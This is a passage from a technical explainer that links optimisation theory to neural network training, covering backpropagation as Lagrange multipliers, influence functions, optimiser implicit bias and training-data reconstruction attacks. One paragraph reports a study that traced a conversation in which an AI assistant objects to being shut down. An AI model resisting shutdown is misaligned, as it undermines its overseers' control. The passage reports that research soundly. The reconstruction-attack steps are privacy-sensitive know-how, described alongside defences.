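as if q(w) were equal to w. Small updates accumulate in the copy until a weight crosses a rounding threshold.

The two-weight example shows that this update doesn't follow the gradient of any loss that the rounded network has. Training starts at w = (0.4, 0.4) with a step of 0.1 and the layer's error as the loss. The weights round to (0, 0), where the gradient is −1.52 for each weight. Both copies rise to 0.552 and round to 1, which gives an error of 1.368. The next step lowers both to 0.324. After five steps in total, the copies are back at 0.4 and the cycle repeats. The two weights always receive the same gradient, so the method never finds the optimum, (0, 1). Even if training started there, the gradient would be (0.28, 0.48), so the weights could move away.

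The estimator nevertheless works well in practice, including for networks with one-bit weights, but it takes far more computation than GPTQ. According to earlier work that Lifar and colleagues cite, the best results seem to come from using about 10–20% of the available training data for the low-precision phase.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PARQ*, offer a partial explanation of why the straight-through estimator works. They add a penalty to the loss that draws weights towards the allowed values, and prove that their training method converges. Their method approaches the straight-through estimator in the limit, which connects the estimator to a well-defined optimisation problem but doesn't prove that the estimator itself converges.

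Direct results cover only simple cases. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) analyses training on a finite dataset. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that a binary network generated the labels, so a perfect quantised solution exists, which a developer quantising a language model cannot assume.

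## What do Lagrange multipliers and sensitivity analysis say about a trained network?

The straight-through estimator alters one step of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient of the loss. Backpropagation can be derived from a constrained program, and the error signals it passes backwards through the network are that program's Lagrange multipliers. They measure how the loss would respond to a small change at any point inside the network. Sensitivity analysis, another standard tool of operations research, determines how an optimal solution moves when the data change. Researchers use it to estimate which training examples are responsible for a network's behaviour.

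### Backpropagation from a constrained program

Take a network with one input x, one hidden ReLU and one output. The weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the only training example is x = 1 with target 5, and the loss is half the squared error. As in the mixed-integer program for training, the intermediate results become variables and the network's equations become constraints:

minimise ½(o − 5)² subject to h = max(0, w₁x) and o = w₂h.

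The pre-activation w₁x is positive, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and the Lagrangian is

L = ½(o − 5)² + λ(w₁x − h) + μ(w₂h − o).

The gradient then takes three steps:

1. Set the derivatives of L with respect to λ and μ to zero. This gives back the constraints, so h = 2 and o = 6, and the loss is 0.5. This is the forward pass.
2. Set the derivatives with respect to o and h to zero. The first gives μ = o − 5 = 1, and the second gives λ = w₂μ = 3. This is the backward pass.
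3. Read off the derivatives with respect to the weights: μh = 2 for w₂ and λx = 3 for w₁.

Step 3 gives the true gradient because the constraint terms are zero whenever the constraints hold, so L equals the loss for any multipliers. As *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) explains, this means we can choose the multipliers freely. Step 2 sets them so that small changes in h and o have no first-order effect on L. A change in a weight then affects L only through the term that contains that weight.

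The multiplier 3 is also a shadow price. If something raises the hidden value by 0.01, to 2.01, the output becomes 6.03 and the loss becomes 0.53045. The loss has risen by about 0.03, which is 3 × 0.01.

For a network with many layers x⁽ʲ⁾ = s(Wⱼx⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + bⱼ), the same procedure gives

λⱼ = Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ(s′(aⱼ₊₁) ⊙ λⱼ₊₁).

Here λⱼ holds the multipliers of layer j, aⱼ₊₁ holds the next layer's pre-activations, s′ is the slope of the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. At the output layer, λ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. A ReLU that is off has slope zero, so no signal passes back through it.

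*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) describes these equations as a triangular linear system. Each layer's multipliers depend only on those of later layers, so a single pass from output to input computes them all. Changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect would take 79,510 extra forward passes per example for the MNIST network described earlier.

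Control theorists had this method before neural network researchers did. In control, the states of a system at successive times correspond to the layers, and the steering inputs to the weights. Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, traces the method to a 1961 paper by Bryson and to Bryson and Ho's 1968 textbook *Applied Optimal Control*. According to Huchette and colleagues, Werbos discussed backpropagation explicitly for neural networks in 1974, and papers in the 1980s made it popular. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) credits LeCun (1988) with observing that backpropagation's error signals are the multipliers of the layer equations.

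### Prices at the current weights

The equations in steps 1 and 2 are the KKT conditions of a problem with fixed weights. Only one choice of h and o is feasible in that problem, so it is optimal. In the full training program the weights are variables too, so the derivatives with respect to them must also be zero. These derivatives are 3 and 2 here, so the current weights are not a KKT point.

Solving all the conditions together is usually intractable because the activations and multipliers depend nonlinearly on the weights (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026, *Deep learning from a control vantage point*). Developers instead compute the multipliers at the current weights, take a gradient step and compute them again. In the example, a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 1.7 and 2.8 and the output to 4.76. The multipliers change from 1 and 3 to −0.24 and −0.672.

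At the optimum w₁ = 2, w₂ = 2.5, the output is exactly 5 and both multipliers are zero. If a network can't fit all its examples, individual examples can have nonzero multipliers even at an optimum, but their contributions to each weight's gradient sum to zero.

The error signals also give no useful bound on the lowest possible loss. Minimising the Lagrangian over the weights as well as over h and o gives minus infinity, because the term w₂h can fall without limit. The error signals are also different from the multipliers that developers use to enforce extra requirements on a network, because those multipliers belong to constraints that the network could violate.

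### How an optimum moves when the data change

A shadow price gives the change in the optimal value, whereas an influence function gives the change in the solution itself. Suppose the weights w* minimise the average loss J(w) over n examples. Now give example m an extra weight ε, so that the objective becomes J(w) + εℓₘ(w). The new optimum w*(ε) satisfies

∇J(w*(ε)) + ε∇ℓₘ(w*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

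H·dw*/dε + ∇ℓₘ(w*) = 0, and therefore dw*/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ(w*).

H now stands for the Hessian of J, its matrix of second derivatives. If H is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that w*(ε) exists and varies smoothly near ε = 0. Each example has weight 1/n in J, so removing example m means setting ε = −1/n. The predicted change in the weights is

(1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓₘ(w*).

Multiplying this by the gradient of another quantity, such as the loss on a test example, gives the predicted change in that quantity.

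We can check the formula's accuracy on the mean of 1, 2 and 6. The mean is the w that minimises the average of ½(w − x)², so w* = 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing 6 would change the mean by −1, from 3 to 2. The actual mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

The prediction falls short because the formula keeps the curvature of the full dataset. Without the example 6, the remaining loss has a gradient of 1 at w = 3 and a curvature of only ⅔. A Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the remaining data, moves the estimate by −1.5 and gives the right answer. For the mean of 1,000 numbers, the shortfall is 0.1% of the change. In linear regression with d weights and n examples, this fraction averages d/n, so the shortfall matters most for models with many weights.

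For convex models, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) recommends estimating the effect of removing several examples by adding up the Newton steps for removing each one alone. This is a compromise between influence functions, whose estimates for single examples also add up, and a full Newton step, which needs a new matrix inversion for every set of examples removed. If we remove 2 and 6 from the data 1, 2 and 6, the plain influence formula predicts a mean of 2.33 and the rescaled one predicts 2, but the true mean is 1. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), the rescaled version is often about as accurate as a full Newton step.

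### Networks without a unique optimum

Koh and Liang applied influence functions to deep learning in 2017. In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining and called them fragile, because their accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the penalty for large weights, and the method for approximating H⁻¹.

The derivation fails for the two-weight network because the Hessian has no inverse. Any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 5 fit the example exactly, so the optima form a curve. At w = (2, 2.5), the Hessian is [[6.25, 5], [5, 4]], whose determinant is zero. Large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat, and where retraining ends up along them depends on where it starts.

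If training stops early, the gradient isn't zero, so the equation the derivation starts from doesn't hold. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues. At w = (2, 3) it is [[9, 7], [7, 4]], with a determinant of −13, so the loss curves downwards in some direction.

Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as linear in the weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs. In the example it is [[9, 6], [6, 4]], with eigenvalues 13 and 0. Researchers make it invertible by adding a small constant ρ to its diagonal, which is called damping.

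These repairs change what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify the new target, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. For squared error, it is the set of weights that minimises

(1/n)Σᵢ ½(f(w, xᵢ) − f(wₛ, xᵢ))² − (1/n)ℓₘ(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₛ‖²,

where f is the network's output and wₛ are the weights at the end of training. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to the present ones, the second raises the loss on example m, and the third keeps the weights close to wₛ. The result describes a finished network that has moved away from one example, rather than a network that never saw it.

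To test this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples from each network's data, one at a time, and measured the change in test loss in three ways. The table gives the correlation between each measurement and the estimated change, for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Solving the modified problem |
|---|---|---|---|
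| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals per network, the correlations with retraining are noisy, but they show no consistent relationship. The match with the modified problem is close. For most networks, the errors from linearising the problem and from approximating the inverse were at least ten times smaller than the differences caused by the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training.

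Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. That quantity is good enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it can't support the claim that a network would have behaved differently without a certain training example.

### Tracing the behaviour of language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous largest had 300 million. The obstacle was inverting the Gauss-Newton matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block of the matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The paper's method, EK-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's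 inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For this layer, each of the two would have about 16.8 million entries.

One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the conversation but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal doesn't want its crew to leave. Influence also depended on word order, and a text had almost none if phrases related to the answer came before phrases related to the prompt.

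Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and examined models that had not been fine-tuned. They checked their estimates against Bae and colleagues' modified problem, not against retraining. The findings therefore suggest that larger models generalise more abstractly, but they don't show that removing the Hal scene would have changed the model's answer.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models in a setting where they could check the source of a behaviour. They trained one model on the full data and another with the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact removed. For test cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential. For grammar, the table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that were among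 those removed, using the best of three methods.

| Property | Share in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |

The share for facts was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. A plain keyword search found relevant sentences for "himself" 100% of the time, but it did no better than the best influence method on the other properties.

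A sentence outside the filtered set can still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and many of the other high-ranked sentences contained similarly related grammar. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the one-name sentences may reflect how models learn facts, since frequent names are more likely answers. Others may result from the scoring, which scales all gradients to the same length and so favours very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

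Larger models show a similar pattern for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

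### Differentiating through the training run

Instead of repairing the optimality conditions, researchers can do without them. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the whole training run like a deep network in which each training step is a layer. Give every training example a weight vᵢ, normally 1. A step of SGD is then the constraint

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αΣᵢvᵢ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ),

with the sum taken over the examples in that step. Let Δₜ be the multipliers for the weights at step t. At the end of training, they equal the gradient of the test loss. Going backwards,

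Δₜ = Δₜ₊₁ − αΣᵢvᵢ∇²ℓᵢ(wₜ)Δₜ₊₁,

and each step that used example i adds −α∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)·Δₜ₊₁ to the derivative of the test loss with respect to vᵢ. The list of these derivatives is the metagradient. It requires neither convergence nor a unique optimum, and there is no matrix to invert. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, a single metagradient gives a prediction for every subset of the data that someone might remove.

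The mean of 1, 2 and 6 again shows the difference. Training that starts at w = 0 and stops after one step of size 0.5 gives w = 1.5, or 0.5 if the example 6 has weight zero. Differentiating through the step predicts the second value exactly, because one step is linear in the example weights. The classical influence function, which assumes that training has converged, predicts 0.

Ilyas and Engstrom retrained networks after removing random subsets of the data, keeping the starting weights and data order fixed. They compared the predicted and actual test losses by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less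 accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the predictions are linear.

Each test example needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Training must also be smooth, so that small changes in the example weights cause only small changes in the metagradient. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training usually ensures this, but the method then ignores all data from the earlier steps.

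Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried the method on long training runs from scratch. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, leaving out all problems that require adding and then multiplying, and tested them on 200 such problems. For a model with 86 million parameters, the running metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step over 30,518 steps. This compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², well beyond the limit of about 10³⁸ for ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Recht described the same problem in control, where the multipliers of an unstable system can grow exponentially backwards in time. When Lee and colleagues capped the metagradient's size, the scores stayed finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17–0.22, no better than chance in that test.

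Shorter stretches worked much better. In four windows of 100 steps, for a model with 152 million parameters, the median correlation was at least 0.86, and in three of them it was at least 0.99. But the rankings of individual blocks of text held only for one run. With a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, their correlation with the original ranking was at most 0.09. A document may therefore have caused a behaviour in one trained model but not in another trained on the same data.

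Patterns across types of data were more stable, with worked examples and isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176 over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. To measure the net effect, Lee and colleagues removed one type of arithmetic data at a time and continued training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 without isolated facts and 139 without code. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

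## What problem do stochastic gradient methods actually solve?

So far, training has meant minimising the empirical risk, the average loss over a fixed set of examples. A developer who runs a stochastic gradient method on this problem can end up solving a different one. If every step uses new data, the method minimises the expected risk. If the developer adds weight decay, common optimisers keep the weights within limits that are not part of the loss. If a classifier can fit all its training data, the usual loss has no minimum, so the optimiser determines which of the many perfect fits the weights approach.

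### Fixing a sample or drawing new ones

Stochastic programming is the part of operations research that deals with decisions under uncertainty. Suppose the firm in the warehouse example has to sign its leases before it knows next year's demand. It wants to

minimise E[F(w, ξ)],

where w is the decision, ξ is the random demand, F is the resulting cost and E is the average over all possible demands. Usually nobody can compute this average exactly.

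One approach, sample average approximation, draws a fixed set of demand scenarios and minimises the average cost over them. With 50 sites, 100 customers and 1,000 scenarios, the program has 5 million shipment variables but still only 50 lease variables. It is an ordinary MILP, so a solver can prove an optimality gap for it, but that gap applies to the 1,000 sampled scenarios, not to the true distribution of demand.

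The other approach is stochastic approximation, which goes back to Robbins and Monro. It draws a new scenario at each step, moves the decision a little against the gradient for that scenario, and discards the scenario. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) showed in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* that a suitably modified version can match or clearly outperform sample averages on a class of convex problems, despite the method's reputation for being crude and often performing poorly.

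Minimising the empirical risk is a sample average problem, which SGD solves approximately by going through the same dataset many times. A single pass is stochastic approximation. The current weights depend only on earlier examples, so the next example is independent of the weights and its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the expected risk. This no longer holds in a second pass, because the weights already depend on every example.

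Estimating a mean shows the difference. Stochastic gradient descent can minimise the expected value of ½(w − x)² over w, using a step size of 1/k at step k. On the data 1, 2 and 6, w moves to 1, then 1.5, then 3, which is the mean of the three numbers. A second pass over the same numbers moves w to 2.5, then 2.4, then back to 3. Three new numbers would instead bring w to the mean of all six numbers, whose expected squared distance from the true mean is half that of a mean of three.

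A single pass also provides a running test score, because the loss on each new example, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk at the current weights. This assumes that the data contain no duplicates and come from the distribution the developer cares about.

Developers of the largest language models rarely publish how many passes they make over their training data. The usual practice has been to go through most web text about once and repeat smaller, high-quality sources several times, which is closer to stochastic approximation. Image classifiers are at the other extreme and are often trained for hundreds of passes.

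In both cases, developers set the number of training tokens in advance to fit their budget, often with the help of a scaling law, and reduce the step size towards the end of the run. They do not wait for an optimality gap to close. They also compare optimisers at a fixed number of tokens. *LionMuon* (Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared five optimisers on language models with 124 million and 355 million parameters by the loss each reached after the same number of tokens. Nobody knows how far any of those losses was from the lowest possible one.

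### Weight decay and the Frank-Wolfe method

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding the fixed penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient, because the gradient of the penalty is λw. The two differ for optimisers that rescale the gradient. The simplest of these is sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient g:

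w ← w − η·sign(g) − ηλw,

where η is the step size. The same update can also be written as

w ← (1 − γ)w + γy, with γ = ηλ and y = −sign(g)/λ.

Limiting every weight to between −1/λ and 1/λ defines a box. The point y is the corner of this box where g·y is lowest, and the update moves the weights a fraction γ of the way towards it. This is a step of the Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956 and minimises a function over a convex set. Each step finds the point of the set where the function's linear approximation is lowest and moves part of the way there. A weighted average of two points in the box is also in the box, so weights that start inside never leave. Xie and Li (2024) proved this equivalence in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* for a family of methods, one for each way of measuring the size of a step.

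Suppose the loss is (w − 5)²/2 and λ = 0.5, so the limit is 2. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.2, w moves to 0.2, 0.38 and 0.542, each step covering a tenth of the remaining distance to 2. It converges to 2, although the loss is lowest at 5. The gradient at 2 is −3, so the KKT conditions for the constraint w ≤ 2 hold with a multiplier of 3, which is the shadow price of the limit.

Gradient descent with the L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² above stops where w − 5 + 0.5w = 0, at w ≈ 3.33. The table shows two more cases with the same λ.

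| Loss | Sign descent with weight decay | Gradient descent with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (w − 5)²/2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 10(w − 5)²/2 | 2 | 4.76 |
| (w − 1)²/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Multiplying the loss by ten weakens the penalty relative to the loss. The limit does not change, but its shadow price rises from 3 to 30. In the last row, the best weight is already within the limit, so the constraint has no effect once the step size has shrunk, while the penalty still pulls the weight towards zero.

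The Frank-Wolfe method also has its own measure of progress,

G(w) = Σᵢ(|gᵢ|/λ + wᵢgᵢ),

which is how much lower the linear approximation is at its best corner than at the current point. A convex function never falls below its linear approximation, so for a convex loss G(w) is an upper bound on the optimality gap within the box. In the example at w = 0, it is 10 and the true gap is 8. At w = 2, both are zero. A neural network's loss is nonconvex, so there G(w) = 0 only means that the weights are at a KKT point.

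### AdamW, Lion and Muon

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When the gradient is steady, the result is 1 or −1, so Adam is a smoothed form of sign descent. AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models, adds weight decay as a separate term, as in the update above. Xie and Li proved that if AdamW converges, it reaches a KKT point of

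minimise L(w) subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight i,

where L is the training loss. At such a point, every weight either has a zero gradient or is at its limit and could lower the loss only by going beyond it.

The theorem assumes that each gradient comes from the full dataset, that the loss has a continuous gradient, and that the step sizes never increase but have an infinite sum. It also requires β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade from the averages of the gradient and its square. Xie and Li show that if β₁ > β₂, AdamW can converge to a point outside the box.

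They tested the limit on a small transformer trained for 12,800 steps, each using the whole training set. With λ = 1 and λ = 2, the largest weight stayed within 1/λ for three choices of β₁ and β₂, but exceeded it with the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. For those defaults, their bound requires ηλ to be much smaller than 1 − β₂, which is 0.001, but ηλ was 0.003 to 0.006. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes only where AdamW can converge, not where the weights are after a given number of steps.

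Gradient noise keeps weights further below the limit, because it increases Adam's denominator but not the average gradient. If a weight's gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 10, the average update is about a tenth of its maximum size, and the weight settles at about a tenth of its limit. With λ = 0.1, a common choice for language models, the limit is 10, far above the size of typical weights. The constraint is therefore probably inactive for most weights in such a model, and the theorem explains little about how weight decay affects them.

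Lion, an optimiser found by automated search, takes the sign of an averaged gradient and has the same limit of 1/λ on each weight. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that weights starting inside the box stay there and approach a KKT point. The bound on the remaining error falls as K^(−1/4) over K steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps.

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Muon averages the gradient matrix over recent steps, then sets all its nonzero singular values to 1 while keeping their directions. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that Muon with weight decay targets the problem

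minimise L(W) subject to σ(W) ≤ 1/λ,

where σ(W) is the largest singular value of the matrix W. The difference from AdamW's limit can be large. If λ = 0.5, a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 2 satisfies AdamW's constraint, but its largest singular value is 200, against a limit of 2 for Muon. Bolatov and colleagues name Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 among the language models whose developers used Muon or a variant of it.

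The limit itself needs few assumptions. If no update is larger than b before the step size multiplies it, then

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + ηb,

so any excess over b/λ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. This holds for any loss, any amount of gradient noise and any norm. It shows only that the weights enter the allowed region, not that they minimise the loss there. To prove that Muon reaches a KKT point, Chen and colleagues also assume a smooth loss, suitably shrinking step sizes and gradient noise that becomes negligible as batches grow.

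In their experiment with an image classifier and λ = 2, all singular values were below 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limit also held for language models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, with λ = 2 and λ = 4. Implementations that rescale Muon's updates have a different limit. Bolatov and colleagues multiply each Muon update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this makes b 12.8, so with λ = 0.1 the limit would be 128 rather than 10.

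### Choosing among perfect fits

Without weight decay, a classifier that already labels every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger. For example, a linear classifier f = w·x that chooses between two classes by the sign of f, trained on the single positive example x = (3, 1), has cross-entropy loss log(1 + exp(−f)). At w = (0.3, 0.1) the loss is 0.313, and doubling the weights reduces it to 0.127. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the training problem has no optimal solution.

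The predictions depend only on the direction of w, and this direction depends on the optimiser. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves w along (3, 1) and sign descent moves it along (1, 1). Both drive the training loss towards zero, but gradient descent puts the new input (−1, 2) in the negative class and sign descent puts it in the positive class.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, identified the problem behind gradient descent's choice. Let yᵢ be 1 or −1 according to the class of example i. The direction of the weights approaches that of a KKT point of

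minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢf(w; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The margin of example i is yᵢf(w; xᵢ), which is positive if the example is classified correctly. The problem is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This is equivalent to finding the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest margin is largest. For a linear classifier, the problem is a convex quadratic program known as the support vector machine. Like Mangasarian's linear programs, it finds a plane between two sets of points. In the example, the solution is w = (0.3, 0.1).

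Lyu and Li's theorem has three main conditions. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases or skip connections (links that bypass a layer) have this property. The loss must fall off exponentially, as cross-entropy does. The network must also classify every training example correctly at some point during training. For ReLU networks, the proof also replaces gradient descent with its limit for infinitely small steps.

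Training approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. For a linear classifier, the distance from that direction generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log T after T steps (Vardi 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*), so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total. Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on MNIST for 10,000 passes with a fixed step size, and the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, rose only to about 0.00018. When they enlarged the steps as the loss fell, the margin rose to about 0.0012 and the training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Good predictions may not require such long training, since Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that linear classifiers have a sufficiently large margin on most of the data much earlier.

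*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result to the optimisers that developers now use for large models. The constraints stay the same, but the objective measures the size of the weights differently.

| Optimiser | Effect of weight decay λ | Quantity that the margin problem minimises, without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L2 penalty | length of the weight vector |
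| Adam | every weight at most 1/λ in absolute value | largest absolute weight |
| Muon | largest singular value of each matrix at most 1/λ | largest singular value of any matrix |

The two columns are closely related. In the example with x = (3, 1), a limit of 1/λ on each weight gives the optimum (1/λ, 1/λ), which points in the direction (1, 1) for every λ. Sign descent without weight decay also moves in this direction.

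Gronich and Vardi's proof covers only smooth networks, such as those with squared ReLUs. It requires a shrinking step size and assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient descent. To test the result, Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. As predicted, gradient descent had the largest margin relative to the length of the weight vector, Muon relative to the largest singular value, and Adam and a momentum version of sign descent relative to the largest weight. Networks with ordinary ReLUs, which the theorem doesn't cover, gave similar results.

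In an earlier analysis, Wang and colleagues concluded instead that Adam maximises the same margin as gradient descent. The disagreement comes from a tiny constant that implementations add to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If training continues forever, the gradients become much smaller than this constant, and Adam turns into a rescaled form of gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is usually negligible throughout a real training run.

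For language models, the margin results are at most a loose guide. The same words can continue in many ways, so no model can predict every next token correctly, and after about one pass the training loss is still far from zero. Transformers also have skip connections, so they aren't homogeneous.

### When the KKT point is not optimal

For a nonlinear network, the margin constraints are nonconvex, and a KKT point need not have the largest margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLUs and two training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both points with a positive outgoing weight, and the second starts inactive on both.

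The second neuron has a zero gradient and never changes. The first grows, and the rescaled weights approach a KKT point where that neuron has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2. Its output is exactly 1 on both examples, and the objective ½‖w‖² is 4. If each neuron instead fit a different example, the objective would be only 1.94.

The KKT point isn't even a local minimum. Changing the first neuron's incoming weights to (0.01, 1.96) keeps its output on the first example at 1 and reduces it to 0.96 on the second. The second neuron can supply the missing 0.04 with small weights, which lowers the objective to 3.96. Gradient descent doesn't find this improvement because the second neuron is off for both examples.

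Standard random initialisation produces such a start with a fixed positive probability, and moving the examples slightly doesn't remove the problem. The loss of margin can also be arbitrarily large. With the examples (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the objective is 100 with one neuron and about 2 with two neurons.

Some networks have stronger guarantees. Vardi and colleagues prove that fully connected networks with no activation function always approach the global optimum. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights, the KKT point is at least a local optimum if no hidden neuron has an input of exactly zero on any training example. In the example above, the second neuron violates this condition because its weights are zero at the KKT point.

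### Recovering training images from the weights

The KKT conditions of the margin problem also connect the trained weights to the training data:

w = Σᵢ μᵢyᵢ∇f(w; xᵢ), with every μᵢ ≥ 0,

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The multiplier μᵢ is zero unless example i has the smallest margin allowed, so the weights are a combination of gradients at the examples nearest the decision boundary. For the linear classifier with the single example (3, 1), the equation is (0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 × (3, 1).

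Haim and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used this equation in reverse. An attacker who has the weights but not the data treats the images xᵢ and the multipliers μᵢ as the unknowns. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose a number of candidate images, preferably more than twice the likely size of the training set, and give half of them each label.
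2. Compute the right-hand side of the equation and measure how far it is from the actual weights.
3. Change the candidates and the multipliers by gradient descent to reduce this difference, with a penalty on negative multipliers.

*ImpMIA* (2025) reports that the method recovered dozens of training images almost exactly. Images far from the decision boundary have a multiplier of zero, so they contribute nothing to the equation.

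*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to more than two classes, other losses and training with weight decay. The L2 penalty used in weight decay makes the equation easier to derive. When training has converged, λw plus the gradient of the average loss is zero, so w is −1/λ times the average loss gradient over the training examples. This derivation doesn't require homogeneity or a perfect fit.

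*ImpMIA*, a later paper, notes that the reconstruction attacks had worked only on simple networks with at most a few thousand training examples. Its own method tackles an easier problem: picking out, from a pool of candidate images, those that best satisfy the KKT equations and so probably belonged to the training set.

The equations can also have many solutions. The weights (0.3, 0.1) satisfy them both for the single example (3, 1) and for the two examples (2, 4) and (4, −2) with multipliers of 0.05 each. Knowing that inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, would rule out the second dataset, but not every alternative. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) argues that the KKT conditions alone need not reveal the training data, and that an attacker also needs prior knowledge of what the data look like. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by shifting all the inputs by a secret amount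 before training.

Gronich and Vardi leave open whether such attacks also work on networks trained with Adam or Muon. The simple equation for an L2 penalty doesn't carry over to AdamW, because at a KKT point of AdamW, a weight inside its limits has a zero gradient, and this condition doesn't express the weight in terms of the training examples.

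## Why does gradient descent succeed despite the worst-case results?

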